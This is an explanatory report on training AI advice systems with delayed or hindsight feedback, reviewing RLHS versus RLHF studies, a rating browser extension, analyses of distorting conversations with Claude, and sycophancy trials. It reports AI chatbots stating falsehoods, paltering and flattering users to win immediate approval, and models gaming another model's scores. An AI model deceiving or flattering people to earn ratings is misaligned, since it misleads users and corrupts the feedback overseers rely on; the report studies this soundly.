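The RLHF chatbot's rating fell by more than a point once people learned the facts, while the RLHS chatbot's rating barely changed. People's first ratings of the RLHS chatbot also predicted how well their purchases had turned out, but first ratings of the RLHF chatbot had no detectable relation to the outcome. Immediate ratings are thus more informative when the chatbot is honest, which is a problem for anyone using them to check whether it is honest.

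Before learning which chatbot was honest, people were about as satisfied with it as with the dishonest one, which is good news for a company considering the method. The difference of 0.05 points is well within chance, and with about 100 people per chatbot, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 points in favor of the honest chatbot to 0.3 points in favor of the dishonest one. These immediate ratings also complicate the case against immediate feedback, because if real customers like the two equally, their star ratings would not push a chatbot strongly toward false claims. The simulated customers did favor the misleading chatbot, and training amplified that preference. Real customers might share it when they see two chats side by side, as the simulated customers did, but participants in this study saw only one.

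The sample is also effectively smaller than 200, because the chatbots' replies were written in advance and everyone who asked the same question in the same scenario read the same answer. The study therefore tests ten sets of replies from each chatbot. The RLHF chatbot gave false information in eight of the ten scenarios and the RLHS chatbot in none. That is a large difference, and RLHS also scored higher on utility and on the second rating in most scenarios. But the very small p-values in the paper (4 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference in utility) come from tests that compare individual participants. They are good evidence that people fared better with these particular replies, but weaker evidence of how the chatbots would do in other scenarios.

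Participants also didn't spend their own money. They received $1.10 for a task with a median length of 4 minutes and 54 seconds, and the researchers assigned them the requirement. Returning an item took one click, and they had no physical product to send back.

### Was it the delay or the information?

The experiments suggest that hindsight helps because the evaluator knows the outcome, rather than because time has passed. Liang and colleagues give this explanation in later versions of their paper, but the abstract of an early version, for a 2024 workshop, credited the benefit to "simply delaying human feedback". No time passes for a simulated customer, and the only change is that her prompt now contains the result. The human participants learned the result within a session of about five minutes, which is too short for a mood to pass or a product to wear out.

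The human study comes close to testing whether waiting alone changes ratings, because participants who bought nothing rated the chatbot twice and learned nothing in between. If their ratings held steady while the buyers' ratings fell, what the buyers learned must have made the difference. The reported averages combine the two groups, so they don't show whether this happened. A fuller experiment would separate the effects of delay and information by having some people rate the chat again a week later without learning anything new, and showing others the specifications before they rated it at all.

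If the gains from RLHS come from the information that hindsight gives the evaluator, a simpler method might work as well. In the marketplace, the outcome reveals the same fact that the chatbot stated or misstated, so an evaluator who had the product list open while reading the chat could catch a false 8K claim immediately, without a simulated purchase. Oracle hindsight is close to this, but it gives the evaluator the full information only after the decision. To show that simulating consequences is worthwhile, RLHS would have to outperform feedback from an evaluator who just checks the facts.

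Simulating a purchase may be a better test of advice than fact-checking, for two reasons. First, a simulation weighs each error by its effect on the customer. A chatbot that gets the refresh rate wrong does little harm to a customer who only cares about resolution, but a fact-checker would count that mistake like any other. Second, a simulation can catch advice that misleads without containing a false statement. If a salesman truthfully praises a television's color and sound but doesn't mention that it is 4K, his customer buys the wrong set even though every statement passes a fact-check.

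This second kind of advice is common in the marketplace. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues call it paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. They used a regression to estimate how much each of four misleading habits lowered a customer's utility when the other three stayed the same. Before RLHF, paltering lowered utility by 0.49 points and unverified claims lowered it by 0.58, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. After RLHF, paltering lowered it by 0.89 and unverified claims by 0.53. Fact-checking individual sentences is therefore likely to miss the trained chatbot's most harmful habit. These comparisons cover only the original chatbots and their RLHF versions, so we cannot tell from them how much paltering remains after training with hindsight.

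### What partial hindsight misses

An outcome also has to show what the customer gave up. In the dishwasher case from the previous section, the customer paid $950 without learning that a $770 machine would also have met her requirement. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, but the chatbot had falsely called the $950 machine the only suitable one. The customer said she had heard nothing about the other two machines and was buying the only one she knew to be suitable.

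Her purchase had a utility score of 770/950, or 0.81. In the same scenario, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback steered the customer to a $584 machine whose racks the product list did not describe. She bought it, believing it met her requirement. That chatbot's claim had no support, while the one trained with hindsight made a true claim about one machine but gave a false impression of the others. This is an improvement for this customer, but a chatbot that thoroughly learned to mislead in this way could sell the most expensive suitable product every time.

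A related weakness is that partial hindsight can't expose a chatbot's mistake when the customer leaves without buying. Suppose a chatbot says that nothing in the shop has 8K when one of the sets does. The customer goes home without a television and has no purchase to examine, so an overcautious chatbot can look honest. Comparing two stores gives some protection. If the other store's chatbot recommended the 8K set and the outcome proved it right, the customer can tell that the first one was wrong. But if both chatbots make the same mistake, neither loses the comparison.

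Oracle hindsight would expose all of these errors, but the world model would need information about every product the customer might have chosen. That is possible with three televisions but much harder with careers, where people may never learn how a job they turned down would have gone.

### Can a model stand in for the customer?

RLHS also depends on the simulated customer, Llama-3.1-70B, reacting to advice as people do. If it reacts differently, the chatbot learns to give advice that suits the simulation rather than real customers. Liang and colleagues compared the model with people on ten scenarios from the training set. Thirty people worked through each scenario, visiting both stores, deciding what to buy and choosing the store they preferred. The model's preferred store matched the majority's in all ten scenarios, and its purchasing decisions matched people's with 95% accuracy.

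Matching the majority on all ten scenarios is weaker evidence than "100%" suggests, because a model that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score. Majority voting also hides disagreement. If 62% of people prefer one store and the model picks it, the model agrees with a randomly chosen person 62% of the time, but with the majority of a group of thirty nearly nine times in ten.

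*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tests how well a model can predict individuals' choices. The researchers asked people to choose between descriptions, then had GPT-4o-mini play each person and predict the choices. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it beat guessing for 79.2% of the people. The researchers conclude that simulated feedback may help with early diagnosis but is too inaccurate to replace human evaluation. The 61.6% figure is not an estimate for RLHS, because GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model and matters of taste are harder to predict than whether someone wants a television that meets her requirement. But much advice is closer to taste than to specifications. Liang and colleagues note that the same outcome can be good for one person and bad for another, because people differ in preferences, expertise and tolerance for risk. They suggest building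 simulated users around individuals.

The check also seems to cover only half of the customer's role. Liang and colleagues say that participants chose a store after the conversations and the purchase decisions, but they don't mention an outcome. The check therefore supports using the model for immediate preferences, but it doesn't show how closely the model's reaction to a disappointing purchase resembles a person's. The 200-person study gives some indirect support for that resemblance, since people did rate the dishonest chatbot lower once they knew the facts.

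Training can make a simulated person more realistic, but the result depends on the training target. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to predict what a person would say next in a conversation. When the target was a score from another language model, the scores rose throughout training, but the models gave lower probability to what people had actually said. Letting the models reason before they answered made this worse. Training them to give the real replies higher probability worked better. A developer who wants more realistic simulated customers therefore needs records of real ones, because a model can game another model's scores for realism, just as a chatbot can game a shopper's opinion of it.

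### Does honesty about televisions carry over?

The marketplace chatbots trained only on the simulated tasks, so any change on other tests would mean that they had learned something broader than how to describe products. Liang and colleagues tested them on a version of TruthfulQA where the model chooses between one true and one false answer. For both Llama models, the version trained with hindsight did better than the original model, and the version trained on immediate feedback did worse. The 2026 publication adds HaluEval, a test of whether models recognize made-up information, and TrustLLM, a collection of tests of trustworthiness. RLHS again did better than the alternatives.

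The effect on sycophancy, the main complaint against immediate approval, was small. On the TrustLLM measure, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the RLHF version 0.700 and the RLHS version 0.667. The gap between RLHF and RLHS was 0.033, compared with 0.89 for utility in the marketplace. This is not surprising, since customers who ask which TV has 8K aren't looking for agreement or praise, so answering them correctly gives a chatbot little practice at contradicting anyone. Hindsight might reduce sycophancy more if the simulated users held mistaken beliefs or brought bad plans, and then lived with the results.

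The harm from immediate feedback was also smaller outside the marketplace. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues tested the RLHF models on 2,400 scenarios involving 100 assistant roles. Four misleading habits, including paltering and unverified claims, became about 8 to 10% more frequent, compared with 27 to 58% in the marketplace. Both the harm and the benefit therefore carry over to other settings, but only partly, so a developer would probably need simulated outcomes for each important kind of advice.

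### Simulating consequences beyond the shop

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates consequences that can't be checked against a product list, namely what would happen in society if people followed a model's advice. A language model reads the question and a draft reply, lists events that could result, then lists what could follow from each event, and so on. Each event gets a likelihood, a severity and a time frame of days, months or years. The search stops after a set number of levels, or when all the new events are unlikely.

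The system next picks the most likely and most severe events and identifies the groups of people they would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities. It then describes each group's probable concerns, and the original model uses these descriptions to rewrite its reply. Repeating these steps for every question would be slow, so Sun and colleagues also use the rewritten replies as preferred examples for training with DPO.

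Rewriting alone improved the replies. The researchers compared their method with three other ways of using extra computation: reasoning step by step, choosing the best of several attempts, and having several copies of the model debate. GPT-4o-mini, simulating the consequences of its own advice, won 99% of comparisons on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests. It won between 61 and 71% on SafeRLHF, and between 50 and 55% on WildGuardMix, where it lost about 40%. The largest gains came on requests where the danger is obvious from the start and foresight should matter least. Sun and colleagues also wrote 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to harm later, and report an improvement of more than 20% on those.

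All of these tests judge the text of a reply or a prompt. None shows that the predicted events would have happened, which is harder to establish for a change in economic policy than for the resolution of a television. The method also loses the protection described in the previous section. Its event model takes the reply as input, so a reply that confidently calls a plan safe may lead to a more favorable forecast. RLHS can keep the state of the world separate from the chat because the television's resolution is fixed before the conversation starts. A policy's effects, however, depend on someone acting on the advice, so a simulator needs to know the advice to predict them. A developer could still give the simulator only the action the reply recommends and leave out the arguments for it.

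A second group of projects simulates the rest of a conversation. In *CollabLLM* (2025), a simulated user continues the conversation after a reply, and the reply's reward measures how well the whole conversation serves the user's goal. A clarifying question can therefore earn a high score even though it gives the user nothing immediately. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) uses a rating of one turn as the short-term reward and a rating of a five-turn conversation as the long-term one. Llama-3-70B provides the long-term rating while playing a child or an expert. For emotional support, *MICA* (2026) combines the progress a simulated person makes in each turn with gains later in the conversation.

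These rewards take more of the conversation into account than a thumbs-up does, but they are still based only on what happens in the chat. If a chatbot convinces a simulated user in its first turn that the cheapest TV has 8K, she will probably still believe it in the fifth. Simulating more conversation corrects the rating of advice that is unhelpful at first and useful later, but it doesn't correct the rating of false advice unless something in the simulation can contradict the assistant.

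*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommendation system on a model that predicts how a particular user would respond to an item, given that user's history. The predictions track real ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70, and the resulting recommender was more accurate than one that imitated a larger model's answers. But this "world model" simulates the user's satisfaction, which is even further from an outcome. If people are satisfied with things that are bad for them, an accurate simulation will rate those things highly too.

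Designers of a simulation must choose which results count as good, separately from how far ahead it looks. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training for long-term benefit must make explicit whose welfare it serves, over what period, by which values, and who gets the benefits and harms. In the marketplace, the utility score measures the customer's welfare from one purchase, based on feature and price. It leaves out the shop's profit and whatever else the customer might have done with the money.

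Such a score would be much harder to write for a case in *Position*, the 2026 paper that called for an opt-in mode optimized for long-term well-being. According to a widely reported account, a late-night speculative chat became an all-consuming project. The assistant kept reinforcing the user's sense of progress and urgency, while the user's sleep, eating and grasp of reality deteriorated over several days. A simulation that ended with the first conversation would have shown a satisfied user. To catch the harm, it would have had to predict how the chat would change the person, which is the part of the simulation whose errors depend on what the assistant writes.

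## What happens when real users judge advice after acting on it?

Developers don't need to predict how a chat will change real users, but they do have to find out when someone has acted on the advice and then ask them about it again. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented in November at UIST, a conference on user interfaces, describes a browser extension, BITE, that attempts both. BITE only collects ratings, and does not train a chatbot or treat either of a person's two ratings as the correct one.

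### How does BITE know when to ask?

BITE runs in the Chrome browser and works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. While someone is chatting, a locally run copy of Llama-3.1-70B sorts the conversation into one of nine topics on which advice often leads to action: shopping, careers, travel, homework, email drafting, relationships, restaurants, fitness and productivity. In a test on 200 public conversations, the model chose the right topic 77% of the time. If the conversation fits a topic, an optional pop-up asks the person to rate the answer from 1 to 5 on usefulness, clarity, accuracy and several other qualities.

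The second rating depends on her Gmail account. When she opens an email, BITE sorts it into one of the same nine topics. If the topic matches that of an earlier chat, BITE calculates the two texts' Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. A score above 0.5 counts as a sign that she has probably acted on the chat, and BITE then shows the follow-up prompt. In the researchers' example, a student asks ChatGPT for affordable places to visit, books a trip, and sees the prompt when she opens the booking confirmation.

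A threshold of 0.5 is strict. If a chat about televisions contains 300 different words and the order confirmation contains 100, the score is at most 100/300, or 0.33, even when every word in the email also appears in the chat. BITE would miss the purchase. An email copied from the chat would pass easily, but many receipts would not. Gebreegziabher and colleagues accept that the rule can miss related emails and match unrelated ones, and they treat a match as a reason to ask, not as proof that the person did anything.

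In the follow-up prompt, the person sees the original question and answer, then reports whether she would now rate the chat differently and whether it influenced her decision. BITE also requests her browsing data, a list of the sites she visited with page titles and times, which stays on her own computer until then. The request covers only topic-related sites she visited between the chat and the email, and she can refuse it each time. Under this approach, which the researchers call progressive consent, a person decides about one stretch of browsing when she can see what the data is for, instead of granting general access on the first day. Three participants wanted even finer control, such as approving individual pages.

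### What changed after two days?

Eight people aged 18 to 34, most of them students, used BITE for two weeks. The extension captured 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, an average of 44 hours apart.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
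| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

Most changes were for the worse (a higher harmfulness rating means the person now thought the answer more harmful), but only the change in trust was statistically significant. Between the first and second ratings, trust fell in 32 of the 71 conversations, rose in eight and stayed the same in 31.

This is weak evidence. When researchers test five qualities and none has really changed, they still have about a 23% chance of finding at least one p-value below .05, if the tests are independent. The usual correction for five tests would require a p-value below .01, and the p-value here was .045.

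The 71 conversations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from eight people. All 29 changes in clarity were downward. If each conversation were an independent observation, that would give a p-value below .0001, but the reported value is .068. The test's standard approximation gives exactly this figure when four people all shift in the same direction, so the researchers probably compared each person's average ratings. That method is sound, but the result suggests that a few participants' habits account for much of the table.

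Homework made up 69% of the captured conversations, shopping about 10% and travel about 6%. Relationship advice was rarer. The trial is therefore better evidence on whether people come to doubt a homework explanation than on whether they come to doubt reassurance.

The second prompt may itself lower ratings. It returns the person to an answer she had finished with and asks whether she has changed her mind, which invites her to look for faults. An answer that started with the top rating can only stay there or fall. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts may have made people more critical. Because BITE has no objective record of outcomes, they also can't tell whether the second ratings were more accurate or just biased by hindsight. A comparison group that received the second prompt at a random time, without a matching email, would show how much of the drop comes from being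 asked twice.

### Why did people revise their ratings?

The interviews are more informative than the averages. Gebreegziabher and colleagues found three reasons users revised their ratings, and some depend more than others on events after the first rating.

One reason was that participants had tried the advice. One participant followed a chatbot's recipe, had to turn to YouTube for the confusing parts, and was disappointed with the meal. She described this in an interview but had not rated the conversation through BITE. Another participant used most of a travel itinerary and found it helpful for narrowing down hotels and attractions but unreliable on prices. A single second rating of that chat would have to combine both experiences.

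People also changed their ratings after checking an answer elsewhere. An estate agent, fully confident in what ChatGPT had told her about a workplace policy, emailed the information to her colleagues. One replied that the policy had been repealed. She confirmed this from another source and revised her rating. By contrast, a teaching assistant who read several papers after a chat about a school project raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy.

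The third reason, which the researchers call context reconstruction, was that participants went back over what they had asked, which parts of the answer they had used, and what followed. The participant with the recipe said the repeated surveys made her notice how affirming the chatbot tended to be, and she decided not to take its feedback too seriously.

Her case is the only one of these in which a later judgment counted against flattery, and no bad outcome prompted that judgment. She noticed one of the chatbot's habits because researchers kept asking her to evaluate the chatbot, which won't happen to most users. The case of the repealed policy is closer to that of the shopper's television, because the chatbot had made a definite claim and someone with better information contradicted it.

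### How do people rate conversations that may have harmed them?

BITE captured little of the personal advice in which flattery is most common, but AI companies have records of much of it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025. They looked for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. An assistant might distort a user's beliefs by agreeing that his colleagues are conspiring against him. It might distort his values by calling his partner "toxic" and telling him to leave, without asking what he wants from the relationship. It might distort his actions by writing a message to his ex that he sends word for word, although it doesn't express what he feels.

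To protect privacy, the researchers had other Claude models read the conversations. One model removed those with negligible risk, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's grade, though this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for distorting beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The most common way of distorting beliefs was sycophantic agreement with what the user already suspected, and outright invention was less common.

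To find out how people felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up in each group with the share in the whole sample. They also looked separately at conversations with signs that the distortion had happened, which they call actualized distortion.

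| What the conversation could distort | Approval where there was potential | Approval where there were signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Values | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

People approved of conversations that put them at risk, and the pattern was similar across topics. Approval was substantially below average when users appeared to have taken on a value judgment that wasn't theirs or to have acted against their values. But users who appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it gave more thumbs-up than average.

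Each conversation has only one rating, and nobody asked the same person again later, so the last column doesn't show whether users changed their minds about the advice after acting on it. It compares different people who had different conversations. A user who asks for reassurance and gets it may also be a generous rater, and there is no record of how he would have rated a more careful answer. People who use the rating buttons may differ from those who don't, and they tend to rate conversations that are unusually good or bad. Sharma and colleagues also point out that a rating applies to the whole conversation, so it cannot show which answer the user liked.

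The way the researchers identified actualized distortion also helps explain the contrast. They had only the transcripts, so they looked for signs in what users wrote, which for actions and values often included regret. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on to romantic interests, relatives and former partners, then came back with complaints such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". Someone who has just written that is unlikely to press thumbs-up. People who were pleased with the result, or who regretted the message but never told Claude, would probably not appear in this group.

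For beliefs, by contrast, the selection picks out users who are still convinced. A typical sign was a user saying that Claude had opened his eyes, or doing something that made sense only if the false belief were true. If such a user recognized the mistake a month later and never returned to the chat, he would still appear in the data as satisfied.

In another group of about 50 conversations, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. The consequences included financial losses, damaged relationships and legal trouble. Most of these people still expressed belief rather than regret, so a second rating of the advice at that point would probably have been as favorable as the first.

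Sharma and colleagues also tested whether this approval carries over into training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over a user's judgment and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers then chose the best ones. Letting it choose from more answers didn't change the share of harmful ones much, although the thumbs data would suggest an increase. The researchers suggest training that accounts for users' long-term outcomes.

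Moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common in the rated conversations over the year studied. The researchers don't attribute this trend to any one cause. It could come from training on approval, or from a change in who uses Claude or who rates it.

### Does the appeal of flattery wear off?

People might notice over a few weeks that a chatbot flatters them, even if no single piece of advice reveals it. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues could not test this, because each participant had only one exchange with the chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 adults in the United States to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot, for three weeks.

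Participants who had a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times. The researchers chose topics on which the user was considering or had already done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical support could do harm. The flattering version affirmed the user's views and reasoning. For the neutral version, a second step removed any affirming phrases from the chatbot's replies before the user saw them. Cheng and colleagues' experiments lacked this neutral comparison.

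The flattering chatbot remained appealing over the three weeks. After their sessions, people who used it felt better understood, rated the conversation as more helpful, were in a better mood and were more inclined to follow the advice than people in the other two chatbot groups. Participants felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, while the other ratings stayed flat or fell slightly. This feeling grew faster with the flattering version than with the neutral one, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions. By the end, participants were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the flattering chatbot as to close friends and family.

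People with the flattering chatbot were also a little less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they didn't spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot changed what people compared their friends with. People in both groups felt better understood by other humans than by the chatbot, but the difference was 0.56 points in the neutral group and only 0.13 in the flattering group.

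The drop in social satisfaction was a small, exploratory result, but it illustrates a kind of harm that follow-up ratings would probably miss, because it shows up only when researchers compare groups. A participant whose evenings with friends had become slightly less satisfying would have had no reason to blame the chatbot, so she would have left this out when judging the advice. Researchers could detect the effect across many users by surveying social satisfaction as an outcome measure, without anyone having to work out the cause.

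The ratings in this experiment measure immediate approval after each of 12 sessions. By the later sessions, though, participants had had time to try some of the earlier advice, and a UK trial found that people often follow a chatbot's personal advice. Their experiences between sessions did not lead them to rate flattery lower. The experiment doesn't show how they would have rated the first conversation if asked about it again at the end.

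Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether people would reject flattery if they could compare it with alternatives, which Cheng and colleagues' participants could not do. They had 500 people try all three versions, unlabeled and in random order, and choose one to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected if people had chosen at random.

Their reasons suggest that people distinguished comfort from good advice. Those who chose the flattering version mostly said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In an earlier study by the same team, 391 people rated a flattering or neutral chatbot on several kinds of support. The flattering one scored higher for understanding and for recognizing the user's strengths, but the two did not detectably differ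 on practical advice or new perspectives. Asking users specifically about the content of the advice may therefore favor flattery less than asking a general question. When people in the three-week study were asked how helpful the conversation was, they favored the flattering chatbot.

### Warmth fades faster than agreement

A four-week trial with 2,028 UK adults found a different pattern, but for a different trait. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, expressing emotions, claiming personal experiences and showing interest in the user's life. They controlled it with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. Each participant talked to one version of Llama-3.1-70B for five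 to ten minutes every weekday.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions steered to be cold and formal. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. About half of this change came from people losing interest in the warm versions and half from people getting used to the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two kinds throughout the month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people will approve of relationship-seeking behavior less in the long run than the short-term preferences used in training suggest.

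This is the best evidence that later ratings can correct early enthusiasm, but it doesn't carry over directly to flattery, because a chatbot's warmth doesn't determine whether it agrees with you. Jokes and invented anecdotes probably lose their novelty, but people might welcome being told that they acted reasonably every time they have a new dispute. The studies also had opposite results on one shared measure. Participants felt more understood by the chatbot over three weeks in the American experiment, but less understood over four weeks in the British one. The chatbots, topics and questions all differed, so it isn't clear why.

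Participants with a relationship-seeking chatbot were sadder about conversations ending, and this difference grew over the month even as they found the chatbot less engaging. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking". The distinction matters a great deal for a developer choosing a later signal, because a rating of enjoyment in the fourth week would reduce the reward for seeking a relationship, while a question about how much people would miss the chatbot would increase it. Return visits might also increase it.

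Repeated use can change ratings whatever the chatbot's style. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had personal information about the user and others had none. Repeated exposure affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than the personal information did. If satisfaction changed over users' first week, a company could not attribute the change to flattery without comparing them with a group that had used a less flattering version for just as long.

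### Which flattery would a later rating catch?

People dislike some flattery immediately, so it doesn't take a second, later rating to reveal the problem. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) ran an experiment with 224 people, varying whether a chatbot paid compliments and whether it changed its position to match the user's. When a complimentary chatbot changed its position, people found it less authentic and trusted it less, but they trusted a neutral-sounding one more when it did the same. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Trust and perceived competence were higher for neutral or mildly affirming replies than for critical ones, but fell when the praise became excessive. The fall was somewhat smaller in some scenarios about relationships.

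Current assistants may already flatter users about as much as people like. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave about 400 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the version told to flatter them more no higher than the default, and found the version told to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying. But when a user insisted on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default. Participants' final emails were of similar quality with all four versions, even though their satisfaction differed.

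These results suggest that immediate approval mostly rewards agreement that sounds objective. For a delayed judgment to penalize that kind of flattery, something has to happen that contradicts the assistant, and the person has to connect it with the advice. The RLHS study and the estate agent's case both involved a claim that someone could check. In the study, ratings of the dishonest chatbot fell because the researchers told buyers whether the product had the feature they needed. The estate agent learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed.

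The outcome of a dispute with a friend rarely shows so clearly whether advice was good. Suppose a chatbot assures someone that she was right to skip a friend's birthday, and the friend then stops calling. She could conclude that the advice was bad, or that the friend is as unreasonable as the chatbot implied. Flattering advice makes the second conclusion easier to reach. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot was less likely than the critical one to mention the other person or consider their point of view. The people who believed in conspiracies against them are an extreme case, since they treated everyday events as further evidence that they were right.

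The people who regretted sending messages show that users can recognize bad advice even when it contains no checkable falsehood. Someone who is blocked an hour after messaging a former partner can easily tell that the message went badly, and knows that the AI wrote it. Delayed judgments can therefore penalize bad personal advice when the consequences are quick and obvious and the person can trace them to the chat. Reassurance often doesn't meet these conditions, particularly when it persuades someone to do nothing. A user who is persuaded not to apologize to a friend, for example, doesn't find out how the friend would have responded.

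There is reasonably good evidence that people penalize false claims when they judge advice later, at least when someone reveals the facts. The evidence that they penalize flattery is much weaker, coming from one BITE participant who grew wary of praise and a group of Claude users whom the researchers identified partly by their regret. None of these studies randomly assigned people to flattering or honest advice about a real dispute and then asked them to rate the same advice again after the dispute ended.

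## When does a later judgment mislead?

A user who knows how things turned out has better evidence than she had at the end of the chat, but she may still misjudge the advice. Psychologists have studied judgments in hindsight for half a century, mostly using decisions by doctors, gamblers and generals. None of their experiments involved training an AI model, but the results suggest which mistakes delayed ratings would contain and what a model would learn from them.

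### Bad advice or bad luck?

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the decisions in 15 medical cases on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Some cases came in pairs that differed only in the result. In one pair, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The decision's average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the result was good.

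Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result even when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. Knowing that it is a mistake doesn't prevent it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in their study whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

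The finding has held up in a much larger sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision himself, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. Most participants thought outcomes should count, but even the 44 who said they shouldn't rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a death (0.96).

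Outcomes also affect whom people trust with the next decision. Baron and Hershey had 111 students imagine a classmate choosing card decks on behalf of both of them, with a red card winning $20 each. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. A loss suggests that the unknown deck is a poor one, so switching makes sense after a loss but not after a win. Among students who read that both draws won, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing, even though switching had been the worse choice. Among those who read that both draws lost, where switching was sensible, three became more willing and 12 less.

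This is unfair to the classmate, but it doesn't necessarily harm training. A model learns from thousands of ratings, so good and bad luck mostly cancel out, although they make the signal noisier. If ratings were proportional to how much each result mattered, training on them would favor the advice with the best results on average, which is what a developer wants.

Star ratings collected after the outcome can still mislead because the scale has a floor and a ceiling, so a rare disaster barely lowers the average. Suppose a chatbot advises 1,000 homeowners to skip fire insurance. A year later, 990 of them have saved the premium and give five stars, while ten have lost their homes and give one. The average is 4.96. If the chatbot had advised them all to buy insurance, 990 would have paid for a policy they never used. If those 990 gave four stars and the other ten gave five, the average would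 be 4.01. Training on these ratings would favor the advice to skip insurance.

In other cases the ratings favor caution. Baron and Hershey asked 40 people to rate, from −30 to 30, a man's choice between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. Taking the gamble scored 7.5 after a win and −6.5 after a loss, for an average of 4.7 over many plays. Taking the $200 would average 10.5, even though the gamble is worth $40 more on average. Some of that gap is ordinary dislike of risk, since even a winning gamble scored below the safe choice. A model trained on these ratings would still learn to recommend the $200. Outcome bias thus pushes a model toward whatever usually ends well, which is often the safe option but can be a reckless one when disasters are rare.

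### "I knew it all along"

Hindsight bias changes what people think the odds were, whereas outcome bias affects ratings even when people know the odds. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) had students in Israel read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing which had happened. Four other groups first read which outcome had supposedly happened, and each group was given a different one. On average, students who did not know the result gave the British a 34% chance of victory, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. Reporting an outcome made it seem more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 11 percentage points.

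Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the result. The average shift was still 9 points. People also misremember their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students in a related study estimated the chances of various events. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, students who believed an event had happened remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had.

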